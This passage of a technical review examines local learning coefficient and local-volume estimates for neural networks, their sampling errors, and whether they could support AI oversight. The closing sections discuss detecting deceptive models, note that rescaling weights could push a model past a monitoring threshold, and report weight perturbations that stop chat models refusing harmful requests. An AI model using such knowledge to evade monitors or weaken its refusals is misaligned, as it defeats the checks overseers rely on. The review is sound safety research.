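The first and last solutions are linearly connected with no barrier, since the loss stays at zero if A is held at zero while B shrinks from the identity to zero. The LLC is 2 at every point of this line except the last, where it drops to 3/2. The LLC is therefore a property of a point in parameter space, not of the function that the network computes or of the connected set of solutions.

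The gap between LLCs grows with width. In a linear network with 20 layers of width 10, trained to output zero, the LLC is 50 where one matrix is zero and the others are invertible. Where all the matrices are zero, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula gives 27.5. If the correct matrix is invertible instead, the LLC is 50 at every solution, but the solutions form 2¹⁹ (524,288) separate parts, by the rule of Trager and colleagues. So in this architecture, having the same LLC is neither necessary nor sufficient for two solutions to be connected.

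The formula for the smallest LLC across the whole set goes back to Aoyagi. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that this smallest LLC equals half the codimension of the set of solutions. They expected the same to hold at each point, and Hitchcock and Hoogland use that version to test samplers. For other models, half the codimension is only an upper limit. The loss x²y⁴ from earlier has a zero set of codimension 1, so the limit is ½, but its LLC is ¼ along the x-axis.

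In models with two parameters, the LLC can change only at isolated points along a curve of solutions. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* computes the LLC along each curve from the power with which the loss vanishes there, and only finitely many points need a separate calculation. For the loss x²y⁴, the only such point is the origin. We could assign the whole connected set its smallest LLC, but that value may come from a solution that training never reaches.

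### Star-shaped neighbourhoods

Scherlis and Belrose set a boundary by choosing a threshold, so they don't need the landscape to have one. They measure the local volume of the largest star-shaped region around the anchor in which a chosen cost function stays below that threshold. A region is star-shaped around a point if the straight line from that point to any other point in the region stays inside it. They reserve the word "basin" for the larger region from which training would move towards low loss.

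This definition was partly meant to make an existing method precise. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), Huang and colleagues estimated volumes around minima and reported that good minima occupied at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than bad ones. Their definition is the earlier one that left the neighbourhood unspecified. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the method measures a star-shaped region, because it follows straight lines outwards from the minimum.

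Even a star-shaped region can have infinite volume. For example, weights attached to unused pixels can take any value without changing the loss. Weighting the volume by the initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian, keeps it finite.

For the cost function, Scherlis and Belrose prefer the KL divergence from the anchor's predictions over the loss. The divergence is zero at the anchor, so the anchor is a minimum even in the middle of training, and a sampler needs no penalty to hold it in place. It is also a stricter condition, because a network can have the same loss as the anchor and make quite different predictions. The result still depends on the data. For Pythia 31M, they averaged the divergence over 20 text sequences totaling 10,926 tokens.

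### Estimating a volume in millions of dimensions

The estimator picks a random direction u and finds by binary search the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches the threshold. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume of the region is

V = (volume of the unit ball) × E[r(u)ⁿ],

where E is the average over all directions. With the Gaussian measure, an integral of the density along each ray takes the place of r(u)ⁿ.

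This estimator is unbiased, but it almost always returns far too small a number because it misses the rare long directions. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 3.4 million dimensions, with half of its semi-axes 1 unit long and the other half 10. It has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, about 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the axes and nearly always meets the boundary at a distance of about 1.41, which is too short by a factor of 2.25. Raising that factor to the power 3.4 million gives an error of 1.2 million orders of magnitude in the volume.

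Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often. They multiply each random direction by a matrix called the preconditioner and correct for the change in sampling. In the ellipsoid example, a perfect preconditioner would stretch directions tenfold along the long axes, and every sample would then give the exact volume. For large networks, they build the matrix from the squared-gradient averages that the Adam optimizer already stores. An unbiased estimate of a positive number exceeds ten times the true value at most a tenth of the time, so large overestimates are unlikely. They therefore treat larger estimates as more accurate and tune the preconditioner to produce the largest estimate.

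On Pythia 31M and on a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, preconditioning raised the volume estimates by more than extra sampling probably could have. But on a small test network, a preconditioner built from the full Hessian of the divergence barely helped, although in theory it should be close to ideal. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

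Their figure for Pythia 31M is one in 10 to the power 360 million at a threshold of 0.01 nats, which is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. An ordinary file stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so it describes the network in fewer bits than this supposed measure of its information content. Either the estimated volume is still too small, or the initialization distribution is an inefficient code for trained weights, or both.

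The choice of threshold makes only a modest difference. On Pythia the estimated volume was roughly proportional to ε^(n/2), as it would be for a quadratic bowl, where ε is the threshold and n is the number of parameters. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then change the exponent of 360 million by about 15 million, or 4%. If two networks of the same size both follow this law, the ratio of their volumes doesn't depend on the threshold.

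The same result seems to conflict with LLC estimates, which are well below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian measure cuts off the flat directions. The estimator could also cause the discrepancy. A random direction is almost never exactly flat, so if the loss or divergence is quadratic near the anchor, however degenerate it is, the distance to the threshold is proportional to √ε and the volume estimate is proportional to ε^(n/2). At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, each sample of r² is proportional to ε, but the true low-loss area in a small disc is proportional to √ε. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence that real neighbourhoods are bowl-shaped.

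### Volume and generalization

Scherlis and Belrose tested the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find networks that do well on new data because those networks occupy more of parameter space. They trained one ConvNeXt classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a held-out set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. At the end of training, it had the smaller local volume, measured with or without the preconditioner.

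The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images also became much worse. The difference in volume was detectable even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. But with a threshold of one millionth of a nat, the poisoned network's volume suddenly collapsed, and Scherlis and Belrose traced the collapse to rounding errors in the search for the boundary.

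A network with a small volume can still generalize well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data and compared them in the loss landscape of the smallest dataset. They used the older method, with ordinary volume and 500 random directions per network. Like Scherlis and Belrose, they found that poisoned networks usually had smaller volumes, even when the wrongly labelled images amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. But networks trained on more MNIST or CIFAR-10 images also had smaller volumes than networks trained on a few, even though the networks trained on more images did much better on new ones.

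These results fit together if a smaller volume reflects more learning, whether or not what the network learned is useful. A network has to store more information to memorize wrong labels, and also to learn from more examples. Local volume also shrinks during ordinary training, while the model is improving. A difference in volume is therefore easiest to interpret when two networks fit the same correct data equally well. In that case, it suggests that the network with the smaller volume has learned something extra.

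Fan and colleagues add that volume could still explain what training finds even when each minimum is small, if there are many similar minima. In two tasks, spiral classification and modular arithmetic, the networks that training found occupied smaller volumes than those trained on more data. A volume estimate around one minimum doesn't measure how many similar ones there are.

### Moving the anchor or the coordinates

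The two-weight network shows how much the star-shape requirement matters. If its output has Gaussian noise of variance 1, the loss ½(ab − 1)² is also the KL divergence from any exact solution. With a threshold of 0.005, the low-loss set is the infinite strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the strip bends, straight lines from the anchor (1, 1) leave it, and the star-shaped region covers only values of a from about 0.44 to 2.04. The point (3, ⅓) is outside this region, even though it computes exactly the same function as the anchor.

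Around (10, 0.1), the star-shaped region covers values of a from 4.4 to 20.4, so the two neighbourhoods don't overlap. Both have area 0.24, because rescaling keeps straight lines straight and here leaves areas unchanged. Fan and colleagues give a similar example and suggest that star-shaped volumes may be more robust to rescaling than other measures of flatness. But rescaling preserves the volume only when the two layers have equal numbers of weights. With 100 weights in one layer and 50 in the other, rescaling by 10 changes the volume by 50 orders of magnitude.

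The initialization distribution brings back a dependence on scale even when the layers are equal. Suppose that training starts with both weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

| Anchor | Straight lines drawn in | Area of the region | Probability of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | a and b | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| (10, 0.1) | a and b | 0.24 | About 1 in 100 million |
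| Either point | ln a and ln b | Infinite | 1.3% |

The last row is for the same networks and initialization, but with straight lines drawn in logarithmic coordinates. In these coordinates the strip is straight, so every point of the positive branch is visible from every other, and both anchors get the probability of the whole branch. The divergence and the initialization probability don't depend on the coordinates if we convert them properly, but which lines are straight does, so the region and its probability change.

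A random initialization would land in the neighbourhood of one anchor 1.1% of the time and in that of the other one time in 100 million. Each figure is correct for its own anchor, but both are poor measures of how complex the function is, since the two anchors compute the same one. The problem could also affect the comparison of poisoned and normal networks, because under a Gaussian a network with larger weights gets a lower probability even if its region has the same shape and size. Rescaling both networks into a common balanced form before measuring them would show whether part of the difference comes from the size of the weights.

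Using the whole connected region would avoid the dependence on the anchor. The region's probability under the initialization distribution is finite, and here it would be 1.3% for every solution on the positive branch, in any coordinates. But measuring it would require following curved valleys through millions of dimensions, and in a wide network the region might also include networks that behave quite differently from the anchor. A star-shaped region requires only a search along each straight line from the anchor, so it is practical to measure for a model the size of Pythia 31M.

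## Can these quantities be estimated at a real checkpoint?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the trained weights are exactly at a minimum and that a perfect sampler explores the region around them. In practice, a saved checkpoint is usually on a slope, the program measures the loss on small batches of data, and the sampler takes a limited number of steps. Each of these can distort an LLC estimate, sometimes with no visible sign.

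### Checkpoints on a slope

Write t for nβ and h for 1/√γ, the distance that the penalty typically lets a weight move when the loss is constant. Suppose that the loss around the checkpoint w* is a straight slope with gradient g, so that moving the weights by x changes the loss by g·x. The local posterior is then proportional to

exp( −t g·x − ‖x‖²/(2h²) ).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −‖x + th²g‖²/(2h²) plus a constant. The displacement x is therefore normally distributed with mean −th²g and variance h² in every direction. The mean lies downhill, at the point where the pull of the penalty balances the slope.

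The average change in loss is g·(−th²g), or −th²‖g‖². The usual estimator multiplies this by t, which gives

−t²h²‖g‖².

The variance of g·x is h²‖g‖². The variance-based estimator multiplies this by t², which gives

+t²h²‖g‖².

With t = 10,000, h = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.1, the two estimates are −100 and +100, although the loss has no curvature. Doubling h multiplies both by four. Cai, who derives both formulas, therefore treats the radius h as part of the quantity being measured rather than as a numerical detail.

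Real slopes also curve. For example, a single weight 0.01 from the bottom of a bowl with curvature 1 has a loss 0.00005 above the minimum. The LLC is ½, and t is again 10,000. With γ = 1, the sampler moves to the bottom and stays around there, with an average loss that is also 0.00005 above the minimum, so the mean-based estimate is 0. The variance-based estimate is ½, the correct value, because the variance doesn't depend on the loss at the starting point. With γ = 1,000,000, the sampler stays near the checkpoint, where the mean-based estimate is −0.005 and the variance-based estimate is +0.01. More than 99% of the variance-based estimate then comes from the slope.

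When the penalty is weak, the mean-based estimate is too low by t times the checkpoint's excess loss over the nearest minimum. At t = 10,000, an excess of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 10. Lau and colleagues attribute negative estimates to this error and to the drift to lower loss described earlier. Besides a larger γ, they suggest smaller steps or a shorter run, but these also limit how much of the region the sampler explores. In their ResNet-18 experiments, they removed negative and diverging runs by hand, which they say were too rare to change the curves.

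### The choice of reference loss

The mean-based estimator compares the average loss along a sampling run with a reference. Cai used the same sampling runs to compute it with three references for the five small digit classifiers. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Reference: the checkpoint's own loss | Reference: lowest loss on the run | Reference: lowest loss on a run from the final checkpoint |
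|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 8 | −3 | 189 | 2,045 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

The average estimate is negative up to epoch 8 when the checkpoint's own loss is the reference. Between epochs 40 and 100 it rises by about half, while the other two averages fall by about a fifth and four-fifths, respectively. The same runs could therefore support a claim that the networks became more complex or that they became simpler.

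Using the lowest loss on the run avoids negative values but introduces another error, because noise makes the loss at some positions look lower than it is. Cai tested this on the loss u², for which the right answer is ½. Averaging 64 loss evaluations at each position reduced the noise from a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.00025. The lowest of tens of thousands of such averages is about 0.001 too low. Multiplying by t = 10,000 makes the error about 10, and the estimate was 11.

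Even the checkpoint's own loss may be noisy. Lau and colleagues evaluate it on the whole training set, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland use the first mini-batch of the run. At nβ = 72,400, an error of 0.001 in this loss shifts the LLC estimate by about 72. That is negligible when the LLC is in the hundreds of thousands, but not when it is below 100.

### Imai's estimator

In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an estimator that needs no reference loss. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, derive it from an earlier method of Watanabe's. Let U(β) be the average of nLₙ over the posterior at inverse temperature β. For large n this is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ/β. Watanabe's method measures U at two temperatures and subtracts, so that nLₙ(w*) cancels:

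λ ≈ (U(β₁) − U(β₂)) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Imai brings the two temperatures together, which turns the difference into a derivative. According to the approximation, the derivative of U with respect to β is −λ/β². Differentiating the posterior average directly gives −Var(nLₙ). Equating the two gives

λ ≈ β² Var(nLₙ) = (nβ)² Var(Lₙ).

This variance-based estimator converges to λ as n grows, under the usual conditions of singular learning theory. Takio and Suzuki compared it with Watanabe's method and one of their own, which uses the training loss of the posterior's averaged predictions as its reference. They fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 observations drawn from a single Poisson distribution, where λ is exactly 0.75.

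| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, temperatures close together | 0.777 | 0.23 |
| Watanabe, temperatures further apart | 0.773 | 0.09 |
| Imai | 0.754 | 0.13 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.07 |

Imai's estimator had the smallest bias, but its estimates were about twice as spread out as those of the new method. The case was easy for all the estimators, since the model has three parameters and 750 observations are few enough to evaluate the full loss at every step.

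### Noise from mini-batches

With a large dataset, the program usually evaluates the loss on a mini-batch, which adds an error that changes from batch to batch. These errors tend to cancel in an average, but their variance adds to the true variance of the loss along the run, and the estimator multiplies the sum by t².

Cai's correction measures the second part directly. At each position, the program evaluates the loss on N separate batches. The weights don't move between these evaluations, so any spread among the N values comes from the choice of batch. If their sample variance is s², the average of the N values still contains noise with variance of about s²/N. The corrected estimate is

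t² × ( variance of the N-batch averages along the run − average of s²/N ).

For any given path of the sampler, this is an unbiased estimate of t² times the variance of the true loss along that path. The proof requires fresh batches that the sampler doesn't use to choose its next step. Lau and colleagues save time by reusing the loss from each gradient step, which works for an average but doesn't meet this requirement.

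In the test with the loss u², noise with standard deviation σ = 0.002 should add t²σ²/N = 6.25 to the estimate. The estimate was 6.8 with the raw variance and 0.58 with the corrected variance.

For the digit classifiers, Cai used 512 batches of 64 images at each position, averaging each loss value over 32,768 images. At epoch 40, the remaining noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.0025, but the true loss varied even less along the run, which explains the 77.5% noise share mentioned earlier. Evaluating all 60,000 training images would have removed the noise with less than twice the computation, so the correction is more useful for datasets too large to evaluate in full.

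The correction turned a late fall into a rise. To see whether this depended on the size of the region, Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 of five training runs, using four values of the radius h. Cai checked whether the corrected value fell between epochs 1 and 40 and then rose by epoch 100. It did so in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and radius. In the table, a radius of 1 means that h equals the root-mean-square size of the network's weights.

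| Radius | Corrected value, epoch 40 | Change in raw variance, epochs 40–100 | Change in corrected value, epochs 40–100 | Noise share, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | −346 | +6 | 88.2% |
| 1 | 180 | −242 | +48 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 463 | −8 | +101 | 67.2% |
| 4 | 840 | +76 | +53 | 62.5% |

The direction of the late change is much more stable than the size of the estimate, which grows thirteenfold from the smallest radius to the largest. The regions are also large. The sampled weights moved by almost exactly h on average, so at a radius of 1 a typical weight moved by as much as its own size. The weights would move about as far under the penalty alone, which suggests that the loss constrained relatively few directions.

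The late rise may not come from curvature. Cai computed the full gradient at each checkpoint, subtracted the change in loss that the slope alone would produce, and repeated the analysis. The rise then remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai doesn't treat the remainder as a clean measurement of curvature either, because it was strongly correlated with the slope part along the runs. The experiment found a repeatable turning point in one statistic of one small network, but the cause is still unknown.

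### How SGLD moves

SGLD, the usual sampler, starts at w* and repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2) · [ nβ ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + √ε · η.

Here Lₘ is the loss on a mini-batch of m examples, ε is the step size, and η is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Without the last term, the update would be gradient descent on the loss plus the penalty. With full gradients, infinitely small steps and unlimited time, the positions would follow the local posterior.

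The standard guarantees that the sampler converges with finite step sizes require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this condition. The loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1, and the condition holds only for a single layer. The products of weights across layers cause this rapid growth far away and also make the minima degenerate.

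A run on the loss w⁴ can diverge. Without the penalty and the noise, one step takes w to w(1 − 2εnβw²). If w² is greater than 1/(εnβ), the weight lands farther from zero on the other side, and the next step is larger still. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and nβ = 72,400, this happens when |w| is above about 12. The random term has no upper limit, so an endless run would eventually get there and diverge. But the local posterior is only about 0.06 wide, so a practical run almost certainly wouldn't.

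The guarantees therefore fail because of regions that a local run never visits. Local sampling may still work, but there is no proof that it does. Hitchcock and Hoogland call its success an open theoretical problem, and they think a central part of that problem is what determines the region a run effectively covers.

### Run length acts like a penalty

The length of the run is one limit on this region. In a flat direction, T steps with step size ε move a weight by about √(εT). For deep linear networks with about 100,000 weights, Lau and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁷ and T = 50,000, which gives a distance of about 0.07, while their penalty of γ = 1 would have allowed a distance of 1.

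More generally, the sampler equilibrates along a direction of curvature k only if εT(nβk + γ) is well above 1. A finite run therefore leaves out shallow directions much as a penalty of strength 1/(εT) would, which is 200 here. In the earlier example with three curvatures, the exact LLC is 1.5. A perfect sampler with γ = 1 would return 1.03, and a run with these settings would return about 0.65. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the stated γ is 1, but 3,000 steps at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ correspond to a penalty of about 1,700.

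A larger step size ε would help, but the steepest direction limits how large it can be. On a quadratic loss, finite steps multiply the variance in a direction of curvature k by 1/(1 − ε(nβk + γ)/4), and the run diverges once ε(nβk + γ) reaches 4. If the steepest direction has a million times the curvature of the shallowest one that matters, the run needs well over 250,000 steps.

Rescaling a network can make this problem worse, since it can shrink the largest stable step just as it shrinks the largest stable learning rate. Lau and colleagues ran into this problem in the rescaling test mentioned earlier, where they rescaled small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude. They set the step sizes for each layer by hand, because a single step size would have had to be impractically small.

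Mini-batch gradients also add noise to the steps. If the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, then with batches of 500, ε = 10⁻⁷ and nβ = 72,400, the variance of the mini-batch noise is about 26% of the variance of the deliberate noise. This extra noise widens the distribution and raises the estimate.

### Tests against exact values

Lau and colleagues tested randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the theoretical values over the whole range. The results cover about 100 networks in each of the four smaller size classes, 93 in the 10-million class and 54 in the 100-million class. The researchers attribute the uneven numbers to limited computing time and to runs that diverged.

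The estimates were equally good at weights found by training. But the data had no label noise, so training could bring the loss almost to zero and leave the network very close to a true minimum. At an exact fit, each example's gradient is also zero, which removes most of the mini-batch noise. These tests therefore support the estimator under conditions that a language model's checkpoint doesn't meet.

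Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and rejects some steps to correct the error from finite step size. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so mini-batches and finite steps evidently introduced little error there. But both samplers started at the true weights and used the same step size, so they could have missed the same shallow directions.

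Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark. They construct the weights so that they know the exact LLC at that point, rather than only the smallest value among all the solutions. They compared five samplers at the most degenerate solutions of networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Each run used γ = 1, a million examples and 50,000 steps, and they kept the last 10% of the steps. They also compared these solutions with randomly chosen, typically less degenerate ones in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where the exact calculation is still feasible.

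| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Large networks, most degenerate solutions | Small networks, less degenerate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | None | Accurate only at step sizes where many runs diverge | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | Sets a step size for each weight from recent squared gradients | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes | Too high, with little scatter |
| AdamSGLD | Also averages recent gradients | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes | Too high, with little scatter |
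| SGHMC | Adds momentum and friction | Accurate over a narrower range | Accurate |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum and self-adjusting friction | Accurate over a narrower range | Accurate |

The measure of accuracy was the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. Every sampler had some step size that brought the average error close to zero. Finding that step size requires knowing the true λ, so a wide range of acceptable step sizes matters more than the best result. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD had the widest range and the best combination of low average error and low scatter. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

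Many studies need only the order of the LLCs, for instance to say which of two checkpoints is more complex. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured how often each sampler ordered a pair of networks correctly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes, at least in the larger networks. They began to order networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values, as one would expect if short runs make every estimate too low by a similar proportion. However, ordering these networks is probably easier than ordering successive checkpoints, because widths within one class could differ by a factor of four or more, which put many of the true LLCs far apart.

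In the small networks, all five samplers gave more scattered estimates at the most degenerate solutions. SGLD's estimates there were also consistently too low, and raising the step size mostly caused more runs to fail. This is consistent with the limit on run length, since the loss near such points can grow as a high power of distance and the sampler has to travel further to explore it. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave overestimates at less degenerate solutions. One possible cause is that their versions leave out a correction term that a sampler needs when its step sizes change as it moves. No sampler was best at every type of solution, and the exact calculation is too slow to show whether the overestimates persist in large networks.

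### A transformer without a known answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a small language model with four attention layers. They used SGLD and RMSPropSGLD, each at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003, to track the estimates over the course of training. Since nobody knows the true values, they could judge the samplers only by whether the results were consistent.

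For the head shown, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD, and its runs had fewer loss spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD visibly failed by returning invalid numbers, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning. A single smooth LLC curve from SGLD is therefore weak evidence, since a badly tuned run may look just as convincing.

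The benchmark showed a similar difference between the two adaptive samplers. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jumped to many times the theoretical maximum, which is half the number of weights. AdamSGLD's estimates got worse gradually, and the loss along its runs didn't clearly show that the step size was too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are easier to notice.

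### What a measurement should report

Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. They recommend computing MALA's acceptance probability for some of the steps, without rejecting any, and choosing a step size that keeps the average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average suggests numerical error, which calls for smaller steps (they write "increase" here, apparently by mistake). They also recommend discarding samples until the loss along the run is flat, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

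These checks mainly concern the sampler. A reader also needs to know about the checkpoint and the data:

| What to report | What to check |
|---|---|
| Full-data gradient g at the checkpoint | Whether t²h²‖g‖² is small compared with the estimate |
| Reference loss, and the data used for it | Whether another reasonable reference reverses the trend |
| n, β, γ and the coordinates of the penalty | Whether the result holds at several values of nβ and γ |
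| Sampler, step size ε, number of steps T, discarded steps and number of runs | Whether 1/(εT) is well below γ, and whether nearby step sizes agree |
| Batch sizes for gradients and for loss evaluation | How much of a variance-based estimate is noise |
| Negative, diverging and discarded runs | Whether leaving them out changes the average |

Some of these checks take little extra compute, since the same run gives both the mean-based and the variance-based estimate. A large difference between them can mean that the exponent is still changing with scale, that the checkpoint is on a slope, or that noise has inflated the variance. A more demanding check is to run the same sampler on a deep linear network of similar size with a known LLC. If the sampler can't recover the known value, there is little reason to trust its estimate for the transformer, although recovering it doesn't guarantee success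 on the transformer.

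## Could oversight rely on these quantities?

An LLC estimate or a sharpness value helps a developer or regulator oversee an AI model only if it carries information about how the model will behave. Researchers in singular learning theory hope that it does. Most of their evidence so far shows that the estimates track the course of training, which is a weaker result.

### What proponents hope for

Jesse Hoogland directs Timaeus, an organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) points out that two models can behave identically on the training data but differently after release, a problem that ordinary testing can't solve. At a minimum, Hoogland wants to "disambiguate the deceptive model from the aligned model". Under a hypothesis that Hoogland calls structural Bayesianism, the loss landscape around a model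 reflects the algorithms it has learned. If this is true, researchers might be able to infer the algorithms from the landscape. Hoogland also hopes to trace how structure in the training data shapes the landscape, the course of training and the final model, so that developers could choose data that produce the values they want.

In the 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Daniel Filan that the current aim is "rigorously founded empirical tools" for understanding how structure gets into networks. He worries that training may embed general abilities, such as reasoning and planning, more deeply than the good behaviour developers add later. If so, the good behaviour might be the part that breaks when the inputs change. He hopes for new geometric quantities, beyond the LLC, that would measure how well each learned structure survives such a change.

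Hoogland and Murfet both distinguish these hopes from what they have shown. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland told Filan that detecting a model's plan for a "treacherous turn" was a goal for "someday". Murfet said that researchers had "basically no idea" whether LLC estimates were accurate for language models, and that he trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

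### What an overseer needs

Weights that compute the same function should give the same measurement, or the overseer should at least know how much it can vary. Otherwise harmless drift in the weights can trigger a false alarm, and someone can get a model past a threshold by rescaling its weights. This requirement doesn't apply to questions about the weights themselves, such as whether a model's safety training will survive rounding or further training.

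The estimate should also be consistent across random seeds, samplers and reasonable scales. For instance, changing the localization strength γ can reverse which of two networks has the higher estimate. If a conclusion holds only at one scale, the overseer needs a reason to care about that scale.

Finally, the reading has to be linked to the behaviour of concern. A repeatable measurement is no help if harmful and harmless models get the same value. How strong the link must be depends on the decision. A moderate correlation could justify a closer look at a checkpoint, but approving a release would require known error rates on similar models.

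### Readings that follow training

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed one training setting at a time. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC estimate and higher test accuracy. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimate. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to tell the networks apart.

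The estimator therefore detected a real difference between the networks, but not necessarily a difference in the LLC. Large learning rates also rule out steep minima, and the estimate from a short sampling run partly reflects the sum of the curvatures, so ranking these networks by ordinary sharpness might have given the same order. An overseer also usually knows the learning rate without needing the estimate.

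The results for transformers are closer to what an overseer would want. Murfet described experiments on language models with three million parameters, whose training divided into four or five qualitatively different stages. The LLC estimate changed in ways that pointed to changes in internal structure. The loss curve showed only small bumps, and Murfet told Filan that inferring the stages from those alone would feel like "tea leaf reading". Preliminary results for the larger GPT-2 Small looked similar at a high level. Murfet suspects that big models learn so many things at once that most transitions involve only some of the weights and some of the inputs, in which case an estimate for the whole model could miss them.

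The refined LLC is meant to find such local changes. It varies only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head, and can use a different dataset from the training data. Hoogland described an experiment on language models with two attention layers, in which the refined LLC curves of heads with different functions had different shapes over training. On a dataset with a lot of code, the estimates for induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, rose and diverged from each other. Further analysis showed that one of these heads specialized in syntax.

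Another refined estimate began to fall in the first layer while still rising in the second, which helped the researchers find a new circuit for matching nested brackets and quotation marks. They then switched off individual heads and paths between heads to confirm that the layers were working together. The evidence about behaviour came from these interventions rather than from the estimate. Hoogland also thinks other techniques could have sorted the heads by type.

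*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* has the advantage of identifying behaviour independently of the LLC estimate. A simulated mouse moves around an 11×11 grid and earns more reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in a random cell with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much less reward each policy earned than the best possible one. They could also classify the mouse's strategy from its action probabilities. The mouse usually went through three strategies during training, and the table gives LLC estimates from 25 networks with different seeds.

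| Strategy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Head for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC estimate rose rapidly at each change of strategy. If the designer wanted the mouse to seek cheese, the corner-seeking mouse has learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. The estimate distinguishes this mouse fairly well from one with the right goal. If the estimates are normally distributed, a threshold of about 198 would misclassify around 6% of each type of mouse.

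However, the lost reward also dropped at each transition, so an overseer who could measure it wouldn't need the LLC. In a harder test, the cheese would be in the corner in every training episode. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner would then both earn the full reward, and earlier work found that a mouse trained this way still goes to the corner after the cheese is moved. The study's training runs used random-placement probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7, so they don't show whether the LLC could distinguish the two strategies in this case.

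The estimate also fell gradually late in every run, after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese and its policy had almost stopped changing. The paper attributes this to training moving towards simpler representations of the same policy, which is possible because the LLC can differ between points that compute the same function. But an overseer watching the curve would see the estimate fall while the mouse behaved almost exactly as before.

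There is also no general rule that a high or a low reading is bad. The mouse with the wrong goal had the lower complexity estimate, but Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image classifier had the higher estimate, based on local volume, at the end of training.

### Basins in large language models

Other researchers add random perturbations to a language model's weights and check whether it still behaves well. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open chat models on harmful requests. The models kept refusing under small perturbations but abruptly stopped as the perturbations grew. They used the term "safety basin" for the region of weight space where a model keeps refusing.

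Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this to other abilities in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They moved all the weights along a random direction, which is equivalent to adding normally distributed noise to each weight, and scored each answer as right or wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the general-knowledge score stayed at 0.76 and the mathematics score at 0.84 until the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at a standard deviation of 0.004, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

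Chen and colleagues describe a broad basin of basic abilities that forms in pretraining, and narrower basins for safety, mathematics and coding that form in later training. The widths vary between models, and the safety basin is as wide as the basic one in the Llama and Qwen models they tested but much narrower in the Mistral model. Larger models have wider basins. The basin of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter one, and the smallest Qwen model has no clear basin.

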